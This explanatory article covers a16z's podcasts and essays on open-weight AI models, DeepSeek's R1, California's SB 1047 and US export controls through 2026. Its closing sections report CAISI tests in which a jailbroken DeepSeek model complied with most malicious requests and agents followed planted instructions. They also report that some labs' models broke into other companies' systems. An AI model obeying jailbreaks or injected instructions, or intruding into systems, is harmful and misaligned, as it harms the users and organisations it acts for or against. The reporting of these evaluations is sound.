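# The a16z podcasts on open-weight AI models, DeepSeek and chip export controls

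## The shows, the firm behind them, and their case for open models before 2025

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is an American venture capital firm, which raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young technology companies. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009, and its early investments included Facebook, Airbnb and Lyft, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz*. The firm also publishes podcasts, and since 2023 its partners have used them to argue that companies should be free to release powerful AI models for anyone to download. The argument began as a dispute over regulation in the European Union and California, and later expanded to include DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and American limits on chip exports.

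### The shows and the people on them

The main podcast is the a16z Show, which was called the a16z Podcast for most of the period covered here. It now appears almost daily, and a16z lists an episode for every date in September 2026. Usually a partner interviews a founder or several partners talk among themselves, often with Erik Torenberg as host. Some episodes come from other shows, including Anish Acharya's appearance on Lenny's Podcast, Martin Casado's on a Wall Street Journal show, and The Generalist's *Why a16z's Martin Casado believes the AI boom still has years*.

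The two founders host The Ben & Marc Show and often answer questions that listeners send in on X. a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* lists episodes from August 2023 to November 2025. AI + a16z is the most technical of the three shows. The firm launched it in April 2024 and promised episodes on models, cybersecurity and the tools for building AI products (a16z, 2024).

The feeds share material, so a count of how often the firm's shows made a point can include the same conversation two or three times. The founders' discussion of AI and company building went out on their own show in May 2024 as a16z's *Build Your Startup With AI* (2024), and the main podcast ran it in June as "The State of AI with Marc & Ben".

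Five people do most of the talking on open models and China. Andreessen and Horowitz worked together at Netscape, an early web browser company, and often draw comparisons with the 1990s internet. Casado, a general partner, helped pioneer software-defined networking (controlling computer networks through software instead of through each device) before he became an investor. Anjney Midha was a general partner in 2023 and 2024 and had earlier been a vice president at the chat platform Discord. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Windows at Microsoft, is a frequent panellist in the later episodes.

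### What "open" means

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, which is called inference, or train it further to change how it behaves. With a closed model, the maker keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send in questions and get answers back. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. With a fully open-source model, the makers also publish the training code and either the data or enough information about it for others to rebuild the model.

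Speakers on the a16z shows usually use "open source" to cover open-weight models as well. The introduction to a16z's *Making the Most of Open Source AI*, a panel that Midha led, mentions the debate over the definition of open. The distinction between open source and open weights matters because much of the firm's case rests on the record of ordinary open-source software, whose code anyone can read and repair, and downloaded weights can't be read in that way.

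Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, also makes the distinction between open and closed models less clear. A company can keep its weights secret and still lose some of their value to a competitor that collects enough of its model's answers.

### What the firm has at stake

a16z owns pieces of companies on both sides. It backed the French company Mistral, then the best-known European maker of open-weight models, in a €385 million round in 2023 and again in a €600 million round in 2024, as Sifted's *A16z’s Anjney Midha on backing Mistral, Black Forest Labs* (2025) reported. Midha sits on Mistral's board. The firm is also an investor in OpenAI, which made its name with closed models; Horowitz mentioned the stake on air in 2024. a16z's *The Power Brokers* adds xAI and SSI to the list and puts the firm in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies.

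These holdings give a16z mixed interests in open models, since a rule that crippled Mistral might help OpenAI. But a16z also backs many companies that build products on models made by others, and those companies gain when open weights push model prices down. That interest fits what the partners say on the shows better than the Mistral stake alone does.

The firm also takes its case to lawmakers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, its policy specialist Matt Perault set out its policy agenda for Little Tech, the firm's term for startups as opposed to the technology giants. The firm's policy newsletter gives portfolio companies a platform. In a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs discusses its advocacy goals and the case for open models as soft power against China.

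a16z attaches a disclaimer to its episodes, among them *Safety in Numbers* (2023), the conversation between Midha and Mensch. The views belong to the individuals quoted, it runs, and the firm may hold investments in the companies under discussion. So a partner's remark on a podcast is not formally the firm's position. On the central question, though, the firm has spoken in its own name. a16z's *Investing in Mistral*, which announced the 2023 investment, opens with the sentence "AI should be open."

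### Mistral and the neutral tool, December 2023

*Safety in Numbers* came out on 11 December 2023, the same week Mistral released its new model, Mixtral. In the episode, Midha interviewed Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, which Midha had just backed. The investment announcement and the episode's notes linked to each other.

When the firm reissued the interview as a16z's *Open Models (with Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (with Stefano Ermon)* (2024), it printed passages containing Mensch's argument on security. He said that technology is neutral and that people can put it to good or bad use. He likened a language model to a programming language, because application makers use it to build other things. In his view, people use applications with an interface rather than the bare model, and governments should regulate the applications. He said model makers should make their models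 as controllable as possible and supply tools for measuring whether an application is safe.

He had been making the case all autumn. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that he told an audience in October that models were middleware. In November he criticized the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation, which proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose models. He argued in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2023), that nobody regulates the C programming language just because criminals write malware in it. In May 2024 he told TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, "only" benefits.

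The comparison with C is only partly right. Both are general tools, and most harm depends on how people use them, but a model can write a program for an attacker who lacks the skill to write it himself. The distinction between model and application is also weakest for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on his own machine may be developer, application maker and user at once, and a rule aimed at commercial applications would be hard to apply to him.

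In its own announcement, the firm made a different security argument. It said that no single team can catch every bug, so software that many people inspect becomes "cheaper, faster, and safer", and its examples included Linux and the Postgres database. The firm credited Mistral's community with testing the company's open-weight models, attacking them to find weaknesses and publishing the results. Outsiders can do all of this, but they cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. The firm also listed "less restrictive filtering" among the merits of Mistral's models, which suggests that by "safer" it meant reliable for the developer more than hard to misuse.

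The firm claimed that Mistral had released the most powerful open models in two size classes within seven months of its founding, and that community versions sometimes beat closed models on particular tasks. The passages a16z printed from the interview do not discuss China.

### The Californian bill, June 2024

Six months later, supporters of the neutral-tool argument faced an actual bill. On 21 May 2024 the California Senate voted 32 to 1 to pass Senate Bill 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener. *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) presented the margin as a surprise to the technology industry. The firm then published an edited version of that conversation, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), which summarises the bill as it stood. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training,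 a developer would have to certify that the model would not provide "hazardous capabilities". Developers would be liable for harm done with their models, including versions that others had altered, and misleading the new state regulator could count as perjury.

Midha objected first to the threshold. He said that algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, so a fixed number would soon cover many more models than the largest ones from the biggest companies. But if better algorithms let a smaller training run match today's 10^26-operation model, that run would fall below the threshold, and the law would cover too little. Cheaper computing does bring more developers over the threshold, but it also lowers the cost of the same run each year, which makes the run less likely to meet the $100 million condition. His objection that the law left unclear what the $100 million includes was stronger.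 Salaries, data, failed runs and the cost of somebody else's base model could each count or not, and a large company can afford the lawyers to argue about it.

The interviewer said that Apple's Macintosh G4 of the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill, and Midha called this a great example. The comparison is mistaken because the bill's threshold of 10^26 is a total number of operations, not a speed. At roughly a billion operations a second, the G4 would have needed about three billion years to reach it.

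On liability, he argued that no developer can prove a negative, and that blaming one for a modified model is like blaming a carmaker for a crash in a car that its driver had rebuilt. He said the bill would drive founders abroad and leave open-source research in the United States "completely crushed". His liability argument bears most directly on open weights, because a company that has published its weights cannot monitor users or cut them off, as a company with a closed model can. The same liability is therefore a much heavier burden for open-weight developers. The two sides disagreed about whether this was a defect in the bill or a fair consequence of releasing weights that cannot be recalled.

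Supporters replied that liability was nothing new. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told 80,000 Hours that software companies are wrong to think they are immune from lawsuits, and that no general rule of law excuses a harm because a computer caused it. Wiener told Lawfare that he had shown he was willing to make significant changes, but that some opponents wanted no regulation of AI at all. Midha's alternative was to aim the law at malicious users, with "zero liability at the model layer". For the models themselves, this was close to the position Wiener described.

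Midha thought legislators had confused security with safety. He regarded models going rogue as largely science fiction. To him the real dangers were familiar ones, such as targeted phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, which AI let attackers carry out faster and at greater scale, and the answer was to spend on defence. This is an early form of the marginal-risk argument, that a technology should be judged by the danger it adds to what people can already do. Midha conceded more than he seemed to notice, since a large enough gain in speed and scale is itself an added danger.

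He cited the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as evidence for openness, since Google published it and OpenAI built on it. The example is a good argument for publishing research but a weaker one for releasing weights, because OpenAI could learn from the idea without Google's weights. He also named Mistral as a company whose releases let startups build on its investment. The edited text introduces him as an a16z partner but does not mention his seat on Mistral's board.

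Midha did not name China, but he spoke of "adversarial countries" that were not slowing down. He called the bill a kind of asymmetric warfare that America would wage on itself, and he wanted the United States and its allies to collaborate on open source. He ended by asking Californian listeners to call their assembly members. Casado also argued against the bill on an outside podcast after it had passed the lower house. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

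### The founders on monopoly and China

Andreessen and Horowitz recorded "The State of AI" in April 2024, before the Senate vote, and spent most of it on how startups can survive alongside the big AI companies. The episode's transcript does not label the speakers, but Andreessen addresses Horowitz by name often enough for readers to tell them apart.

Horowitz thought the leading models were converging. He said only people who study them could tell Claude, Meta's Llama and the models from OpenAI and Mistral apart. He added that a startup could distil a large model and get something "very, very smart at a lot less cost". He tentatively suggested that model makers would push each other's prices as low as possible, while the profit went to the tools and applications around the models. Andreessen expected models to spread as computers had, from a few mainframes to phones and thermostats, with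 sizes and prices to suit every use. On this view, open models are one of several reasons why no single company will control AI.

Horowitz warned that regulation could put AI under the control of a few large companies. He argued that the internet had prospered while it was open, before companies such as Google came to control it, and that AI could either stay open or follow the same path. If "misguided regulation" handed AI to those same companies, America would lose everyone else's efforts and put itself at a "huge disadvantage", especially against China. He accused Google and Microsoft of calling AI too dangerous to be open while they bought every chip they could get. Andreessen added that these companies could not even stop Chinese spies from stealing their chip plans. Horowitz said their campaign against open AI had "nothing to do with security" and was only about monopoly.

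The hosts cited no bill, filing or speech in which either company had asked for a ban on open models. Google had released the weights of its Gemma models that February. Microsoft had also put the weights of its small model Phi online. Phi came out the day before the recording, and Andreessen had just praised it. By early November a16z and Microsoft's leaders had signed a joint statement on policy for AI startups, which prompted a16z's *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*. Incumbents may still like rules their rivals cannot afford, but this record makes the motive look less settled than Horowitz claimed.

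His argument about China is also incomplete. Open weights help American startups, but a Chinese laboratory can download them on the same day. Openness favours the United States only if Americans gain more from it than their rivals do, perhaps because they have more chips or more startups, or because the world comes to depend on American models. Neither Horowitz nor Midha compared those gains in these episodes. Both treated China, or the unnamed adversary, as a competitor that American rules would help, and neither discussed what would follow if the leading open model were Chinese. The shows had to address that question in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

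## The February 2025 episode on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. R1 did about as well on standard tests as o1, OpenAI's closed reasoning model. Anyone could download the weights of V3 and R1. The a16z Podcast devoted a full episode to DeepSeek on 6 February.

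### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that R1 is open-weight but not fully open source, because DeepSeek didn't release the training data. DeepSeek did disclose more than was usual about how it had trained the model.

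V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token, which is a word or part of a word. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through only a few small parts of the network. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s, weakened chips that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules.

The "$5.6m" figure that made headlines comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report says this total excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries. The figure is therefore the cost of one successful training run, and is comparable only to the cost of another company's single run, not to a yearly budget.

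It is also the price of V3, not of R1. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning. The model tries problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In a trial version called R1-Zero, this raised the score on a mathematics competition for American high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account in Nature. They put the cost in a supplement. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that training used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1, and that making training data took another 5,000 chip hours. At V3's rate of $2 per chip hour, that adds about $0.29 million.

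| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | about 101,000 | about $0.20 million |
| R1 | about 41,000 | about $0.08 million |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

Some people, including the entrepreneur Neal Khosla, thought DeepSeek had faked the cost. Khosla called the release a Chinese state "psyop" in a post that Hetzner (2025) reproduced in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides independent evidence against this. It uses standard formulas to estimate that a model with V3's size and training data would need about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5 million chip hours, which is close to what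 DeepSeek reported. V3 was an efficient model that followed the known relation between size, data and computing.

By these figures, V3 was below both thresholds in California's SB 1047. It used about 1/35 of the threshold number of operations, and its final run cost about 1/18 of the threshold amount.

### The Sputnik remark and the episode

On Sunday 26 January Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race in 1957. By then DeepSeek's free app had reached the top of Apple's download chart. On Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17%, according to *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan's commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Investors feared that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed fewer of them.

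Sinofsky and Casado's *DeepSeek* (2025) rephrased Andreessen's line as a question, "America's Sputnik Moment for AI?" Steph Smith hosted the 43-minute episode. a16z's page for it has a description but no transcript. The notes list the chapters and link to two essays, one by Sinofsky and one by Alex Rampell, another a16z partner. With no essay by Casado, the written record covers Sinofsky's side of the conversation more fully than his.

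The description attributes the excitement first to R1's performance and MIT licence. It then cites "an alleged $5.6m cost" for R1, although that figure was for V3, and a claim that the methods may be 45 times more efficient. Neither the description nor the essays give a baseline for that claim, so the number means little.

The licence features prominently in the episode's description, but the hosts covered it in a two-minute chapter that also dealt with R1's reasoning traces, the visible working that the model produces. According to a16z's timecodes, the chapters on which layers of the industry would make money and on "scaling up vs scaling out" each ran more than seven minutes, and the one on Sputnik about six. A company can build a product on R1 without asking DeepSeek, and other developers can study the traces or train their own models on them. However, the licence does not oblige DeepSeek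 to publish its next model, so a business that relies on free Chinese weights still depends on what a Chinese company chooses to release. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that people can train a public model further and weaken its safety protections.

### A cheap rival and the history of the internet

*DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, an essay in Sinofsky's newsletter Hardcore Software, argues that somebody was bound to build a model like DeepSeek's. The largest American companies had money and data centres, so they improved AI by adding more of both, which he called scaling up. In his account of computing history, that phase ends when someone "scales out" by replacing the big, fast machine with many small, cheap ones. Mainframes gave way to minicomputers, then to personal computers and phones.

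Sinofsky's main example was AT&T. When Microsoft met the telephone company to discuss the "information superhighway", AT&T thought internet technology was a toy because it could not guarantee the quality of a connection, and planned to enlarge the phone network instead. Cisco then built the network with internet technology, without tens of billions of dollars. Sinofsky compared China to Cisco. China had many more engineers than data centres, so its engineers looked for methods that needed less hardware. He thought the American limits on chips were a detail, because any outsider with different constraints would have found another way. He also rejected the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that China was destined to out-engineer the United States.

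The V3 report supports part of this. DeepSeek's engineers trained with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computing than the usual 16-bit ones, and wrote software that kept chips computing while data moved between them. Engineers with unlimited chips have less reason to do this work.

But Sinofsky was wrong to present DeepSeek as a clear example of scaling out when he wrote that it "runs on commodity, disconnected hardware". DeepSeek trained V3 on a single cluster of 2,048 specialised chips, joined by a fast network that its engineers worked hard to use fully. Running the full model also takes a lot of hardware, since its 671 billion weights fill 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. His description fits the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 much better. The R1 team listed "sufficient computational resources" among what reinforcement learning needs, so a rival with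 more chips can use DeepSeek's method and take it further.

The history is also selective. In advanced chipmaking, for example, factories have become more expensive with each generation, fewer companies can afford them, and no cheap outsider has emerged. After one week with the model, Sinofsky admitted that his reading was "all confirmation bias for me." His weaker claim, that a much cheaper competitor would appear before long, holds up better than his claim about which kind of technology wins.

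### Where the money would go

If models become cheap and interchangeable, their makers can't charge much for them. Hardcore Software describes two ways large companies cope with this. They can bundle AI into a product that customers already buy, as Microsoft did with its web browser, or they can give it away and earn money from a related business, as Google does with Android. A company that sells only models can do neither. Sinofsky expected either a new Cisco, which would build a business on the cheap technology, or a few giants that would bundle it for everybody.

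He added that customers do not accept rising prices for computing. Microsoft and Google had tried charging extra for AI features, and he thought they took about a year to back down. This view fits Horowitz's 2024 guess that the profit would go to tools and applications, and it also serves the interests of a16z, which invests in both.

Casado later took the opposite possibility seriously, saying that the leading laboratories might "consume the entire application layer" if they could raise three times as much money as all the companies building on their models combined. He said this in Latent Space's *Inside AI’s $10B+ Capital Flywheel*, which a16z also ran on its main show. Cheap models do not prevent this, because a laboratory whose model has become a commodity has a stronger reason to move into applications and can use investors' money to do so at a loss.

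### The gift and the Jevons effect

Rampell's essay, *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025), appeared on 31 January. He wrote that opponents of open American models had feared China would copy them, but American companies were now copying an open Chinese one. He took this as proof that the Biden administration's policy had been counterproductive. In his view, the gift was a free, capable model and a shock that might push government and business to act.

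Rampell expected the low cost to increase the use of AI, through what economists call the Jevons effect. James Watt's steam engine got more work out of each ton of coal, but coal use went up because cheaper power made engines worth installing in many more places. Rampell thought products such as an AI nurse or an AI legal assistant would likewise spread as the models underneath them got cheaper.

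Rampell did not spell out that the effect depends on how much demand grows. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing it used to, total computing rises only if people want more than ten times as many answers. If they want five times as many, use has grown but the demand for chips has halved. In economists' terms, the price elasticity of demand must be greater than one. Nvidia's shareholders were worried about demand for chips, which can fall even as people use more AI.

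They also took comfort from R1 because a reasoning model uses computing power to work through a problem as well as to answer it. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds or thousands of tokens. In March the AI + a16z podcast devoted an episode to reasoning models, Appenzeller and Mascorro's *DeepSeek, Reasoning Models, and the Future of LLMs* (2025), whose description calls them the future of the field. If that is right, the computing power used per answer can rise even while the price of each token falls.

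Rampell's essay is less convincing when it welcomes American companies building on DeepSeek. He had already warned that an adversary who controls AI models could "subtly distort truth", and gave the Tiananmen Square killings of June 1989 as a subject on which a model's answer depends on who made it. Running the weights on American computers keeps customers' data away from China, but it doesn't remove any slant the model picked up in training. Developers can retrain the model to remove biases they notice, but they may miss some because, by Rampell's own description, these models are black boxes.

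### Whether it was a Sputnik moment

CSIS's Atalan thought the episode fell "short of a true Sputnik moment". The Soviets built their satellite largely without American help, while DeepSeek drew on American research and, as the V3 report confirms, trained on American-designed chips. He also argued that AI progress comes in many small steps, so no single release settles who is ahead.

Others thought the Sputnik comparison too mild. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, noted that few people in 1957 believed the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, whereas DeepSeek was a private company competing in a commercial field. Rampell also thought the analogy understated the event, because software, unlike a rocket, can reach billions of people at once. Both were considering how far the result could spread, and a model that is free to download can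 spread further than a satellite. Atalan was instead judging whether China had shown technological independence, which it had not.

The Sputnik comparison fits a16z's policy advice poorly. Rampell recalled that Washington answered Sputnik with an expensive federal crash programme, which took Americans to the moon. For AI he asked for open innovation, support for entrepreneurs and light regulation. As evidence, he said the number of Chinese startups fell from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024. The 2024 figure is too low to include all new companies in a country of China's size, and he did not say which companies it covers. Sinofsky told engineers to "scale out, not up". Atalan gave more specific advice. He proposed tax credits or faster write-offs for investment in open-source AI, tests for bias in models, and narrower, better-enforced export controls.

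### Spending and DeepSeek's standing since

Within days of the sell-off, Midha predicted that laboratories would keep spending billions on chips, according to TechCrunch's *Mistral board member and a16z VC Anjney Midha says DeepSeek won’t stop* (2025). They did, and a year later, in a16z's *Why This Isn’t the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026), interviewers were asking Casado whether the spending boom was a bubble. He contrasted the $40 billion of debt at WorldCom, the telecoms company that collapsed in 2002, with the hundreds of billions that today's technology giants hold. In the Latent Space conversation, he said there are "no dark GPUs", meaning that no AI chips sit idle as much of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s did.

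The contrast with WorldCom has since weakened. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. Rampell's Jevons argument predicts this boom, but the boom doesn't prove the argument, because the companies were also racing to train larger models and would have bought many of the chips anyway.

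DeepSeek's release marked a lasting change in who leads in open models. In October 2025 Midha called open-source AI "China's game right now" (Nolan, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*, 2025), and in late 2026 the best open-weight models were still Chinese, some months behind the strongest closed ones. Several Chinese companies share that lead. Even in January 2025, Atalan counted three other Chinese laboratories that claimed to match o1. a16z's description of a Horowitz episode, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), goes much further and says DeepSeek is "inside every major US company and university lab", but gives no survey or usage data to support this.

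## The episodes on whether to restrict open models

When the strongest open models were American or French, a rule against releasing them would have applied to the kind of company a16z invests in. By 2026 the strongest were Chinese, and officials in Washington were also debating whether to let Americans use them. Four episodes of the a16z Show span this change. *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) traced Washington's move from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". Horowitz spoke at Columbia Business School that November. In February 2026 Andreessen took questions from Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, in *Marc Andreessen: Who Runs the World's AI?* (The a16z Show, 2026). Horowitz returned in July with "The Fight Over Open Source AI", ten days after a Chinese release revived talk of a ban.

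### The proposals of mid-2026

That release was Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it has 2.8 trillion weights and scored near the top of industry tests at a much lower price than comparable models. The Trump administration already had options from the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organisations that need special licences, which would in effect have cut off American access. Officials had also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

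Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic warned of the threat from Chinese models and asked for a level playing field, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS. On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir and Meta took the other side, signing a public letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Two days later, a16z released Horowitz's episode. According to its description, he believes open source is critical for security, innovation and competition.

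Opponents of restriction have prevailed so far. On 4 August officials showed AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and their makers submit them voluntarily, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text also rules out interpreting the framework as a restriction on open models after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that open models might still face review if their abilities increase sharply.

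Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation. Congress, however, was considering narrower bans. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate defence bill would keep the Pentagon from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, and any model substantially derived from theirs. Neither bill was law, but a startup that hopes to sell to the government might avoid Chinese weights anyway. The supply of Chinese open models could also stop, because Beijing was apparently considering limits on their export, according to Uren (2026) in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.

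The federal action that took models off the market that summer applied to closed American ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounted in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality.

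### What the Biden administration did

The partners often attribute China's lead in open models to what happened in Washington before 2025. In his essay on DeepSeek, Rampell wrote that President Biden's executive order was meant to "bar open source". Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal and policy officer, was more careful in AI + a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). He said the order cast doubt on the value of open weights and hinted at limits on models trained with large amounts of computing power. He also placed it at the "tail end" of the administration, though Biden signed it in October 2023, with almost fifteen months left in his term.

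The order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government, but it did not ban open models. It cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" from open weights, and told the Commerce Department to gather views and report back. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024, recommending that the government monitor open models but not restrict them.

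In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on model weights, but only on those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks". A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its best weights to a single customer in many foreign countries, but could have posted the same weights publicly without one. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

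*Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), a paper by a16z's policy staff, contains most of this. Ramaswamy and Perault praise the NTIA report and the exemption, which leaves Rampell's version without support. They complain instead that the threat of restriction discouraged developers. There were real threats. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for AI, and California's SB 1047 would have held open developers responsible for what others did with their models. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. Perault also recalled on the show that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had talked about licensing regimes, which lends some support to Horowitz's 2024 charge that big companies wanted rules to shut out rivals.

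Casado goes further and says uncertainty about regulation is still keeping American companies from releasing strong open models. He said this in January 2026, eighteen months after the NTIA report and six months after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open weights. Regulation may have played a part, but a simpler explanation is that a company with one of the best models earns more by charging for access, while a challenger can win users by giving its model away.

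### Whether secrecy works

At Columbia, Horowitz argued that the United States can't stay ahead by keeping secrets. According to Columbia Business School's account, he said that even the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, could not prevent espionage, and that clamping down on research now would only slow Americans. a16z wrote in its description of the episode that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that secrecy "was always a delusion". Fortune (2024) reported that Andreessen had called American laboratories the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" in March 2024. He concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI, though he seems to have been mocking people who compared AI to the bomb.

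The atomic bomb is an awkward example for Horowitz. The Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949, four years after the Americans, even with spies inside Los Alamos. Secrecy failed to stop the Soviet programme but was not a total failure. The best-known atomic spies were not Soviet citizens. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born British physicist and Theodore Hall was an American, so nationality would have been a poor guide to who was leaking.

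A trained model is also harder to steal than an idea. A researcher who changes jobs can remember a training method, but the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte per weight, and a company can watch for a file that large leaving its network. White House officials said Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). If they are right, keeping that model's weights secret had some effect, because a laboratory that had stolen them would have had little need to copy the model's answers.

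Horowitz's argument, like Midha's example of the transformer, works better for research than for model weights. Publishing a model also gives it to criminals who could never have stolen it, whereas theft gives it to one rival.

### Marginal risk and weights that nobody can recall

Casado responds to worries about misuse by asking how much of the danger is new. The August 2025 episode discussed this question of marginal risk, and he explained it at more length on AI + a16z. He said that when the internet brought new kinds of attack, experts studied what had changed and governments then made policy for it, but that nobody has yet established what has changed with AI. He cited Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, who calls marginal risk an open research question. Until someone answers it, he wants the law to deal with what people do with models. Ramaswamy offered malware as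 a precedent. He said American law punishes people who send it to break into computers, but not people who only write it, because security testers need much of the same code.

Song's answer does not favour either side, since a risk that nobody has measured may be large. Casado had been less cautious in a 2024 column for Fortune, where he wrote that AI "appears to be tremendously safe".

Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if someone can act on it when it arrives, and Khawam stresses that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Casado came close to conceding the point when he said that a discussion about regulating development might be justified if someone built a system that nobody could contain and showed that it carried a risk today's computers don't. He denied that anyone had shown this. But published weights already meet the first part of his condition, because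 nobody can recall the copies.

The marginal risk also depends on what a new release is compared with. Each release adds little compared with the open models already available, but after ten such releases the public may be able to do far more than it could before the first.

In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Casado could fairly cite that in his favour. But the extra speed counts as added danger, as it did with the attacks Midha described in 2024, and a company can close a resold account but can't cut off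 someone running a downloaded model.

Safety training has also provided weak protection against misuse. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an updated version of R1 with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

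For now, the more dangerous hacking abilities are in closed models. CAISI and its British counterpart found K3 well below other frontier models at cyber tasks, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' systems. This supports the August decision to test closed models first. But if open models stay a few months behind, anyone will soon be able to download similar abilities, so defenders have limited time to prepare.

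### Whose values, and how many users

Andreessen told Patel that the world would run on either American or Chinese AI, and that the winner's values would spread with its AI. As evidence, he said Chinese companies publish their models' scores on tests of Marxism and Xi Jinping Thought alongside the usual benchmarks. "I want my grandkids educated by the other kind of model," he added. Horowitz similarly argued at Columbia that models encode values and that the leader in open source would have an outsized influence on culture.

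The example about test scores is weak. The main results tables in DeepSeek's V3 and R1 reports list no separate score for either doctrine. They give an overall score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions in 52 subjects, including Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. A high score shows that a model can give the answers the examiners expect, and an American model can get one too.

CAISI's tests are better evidence. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Agents running on the updated R1 were twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not neutral in this rivalry, but other laboratories can check both results.

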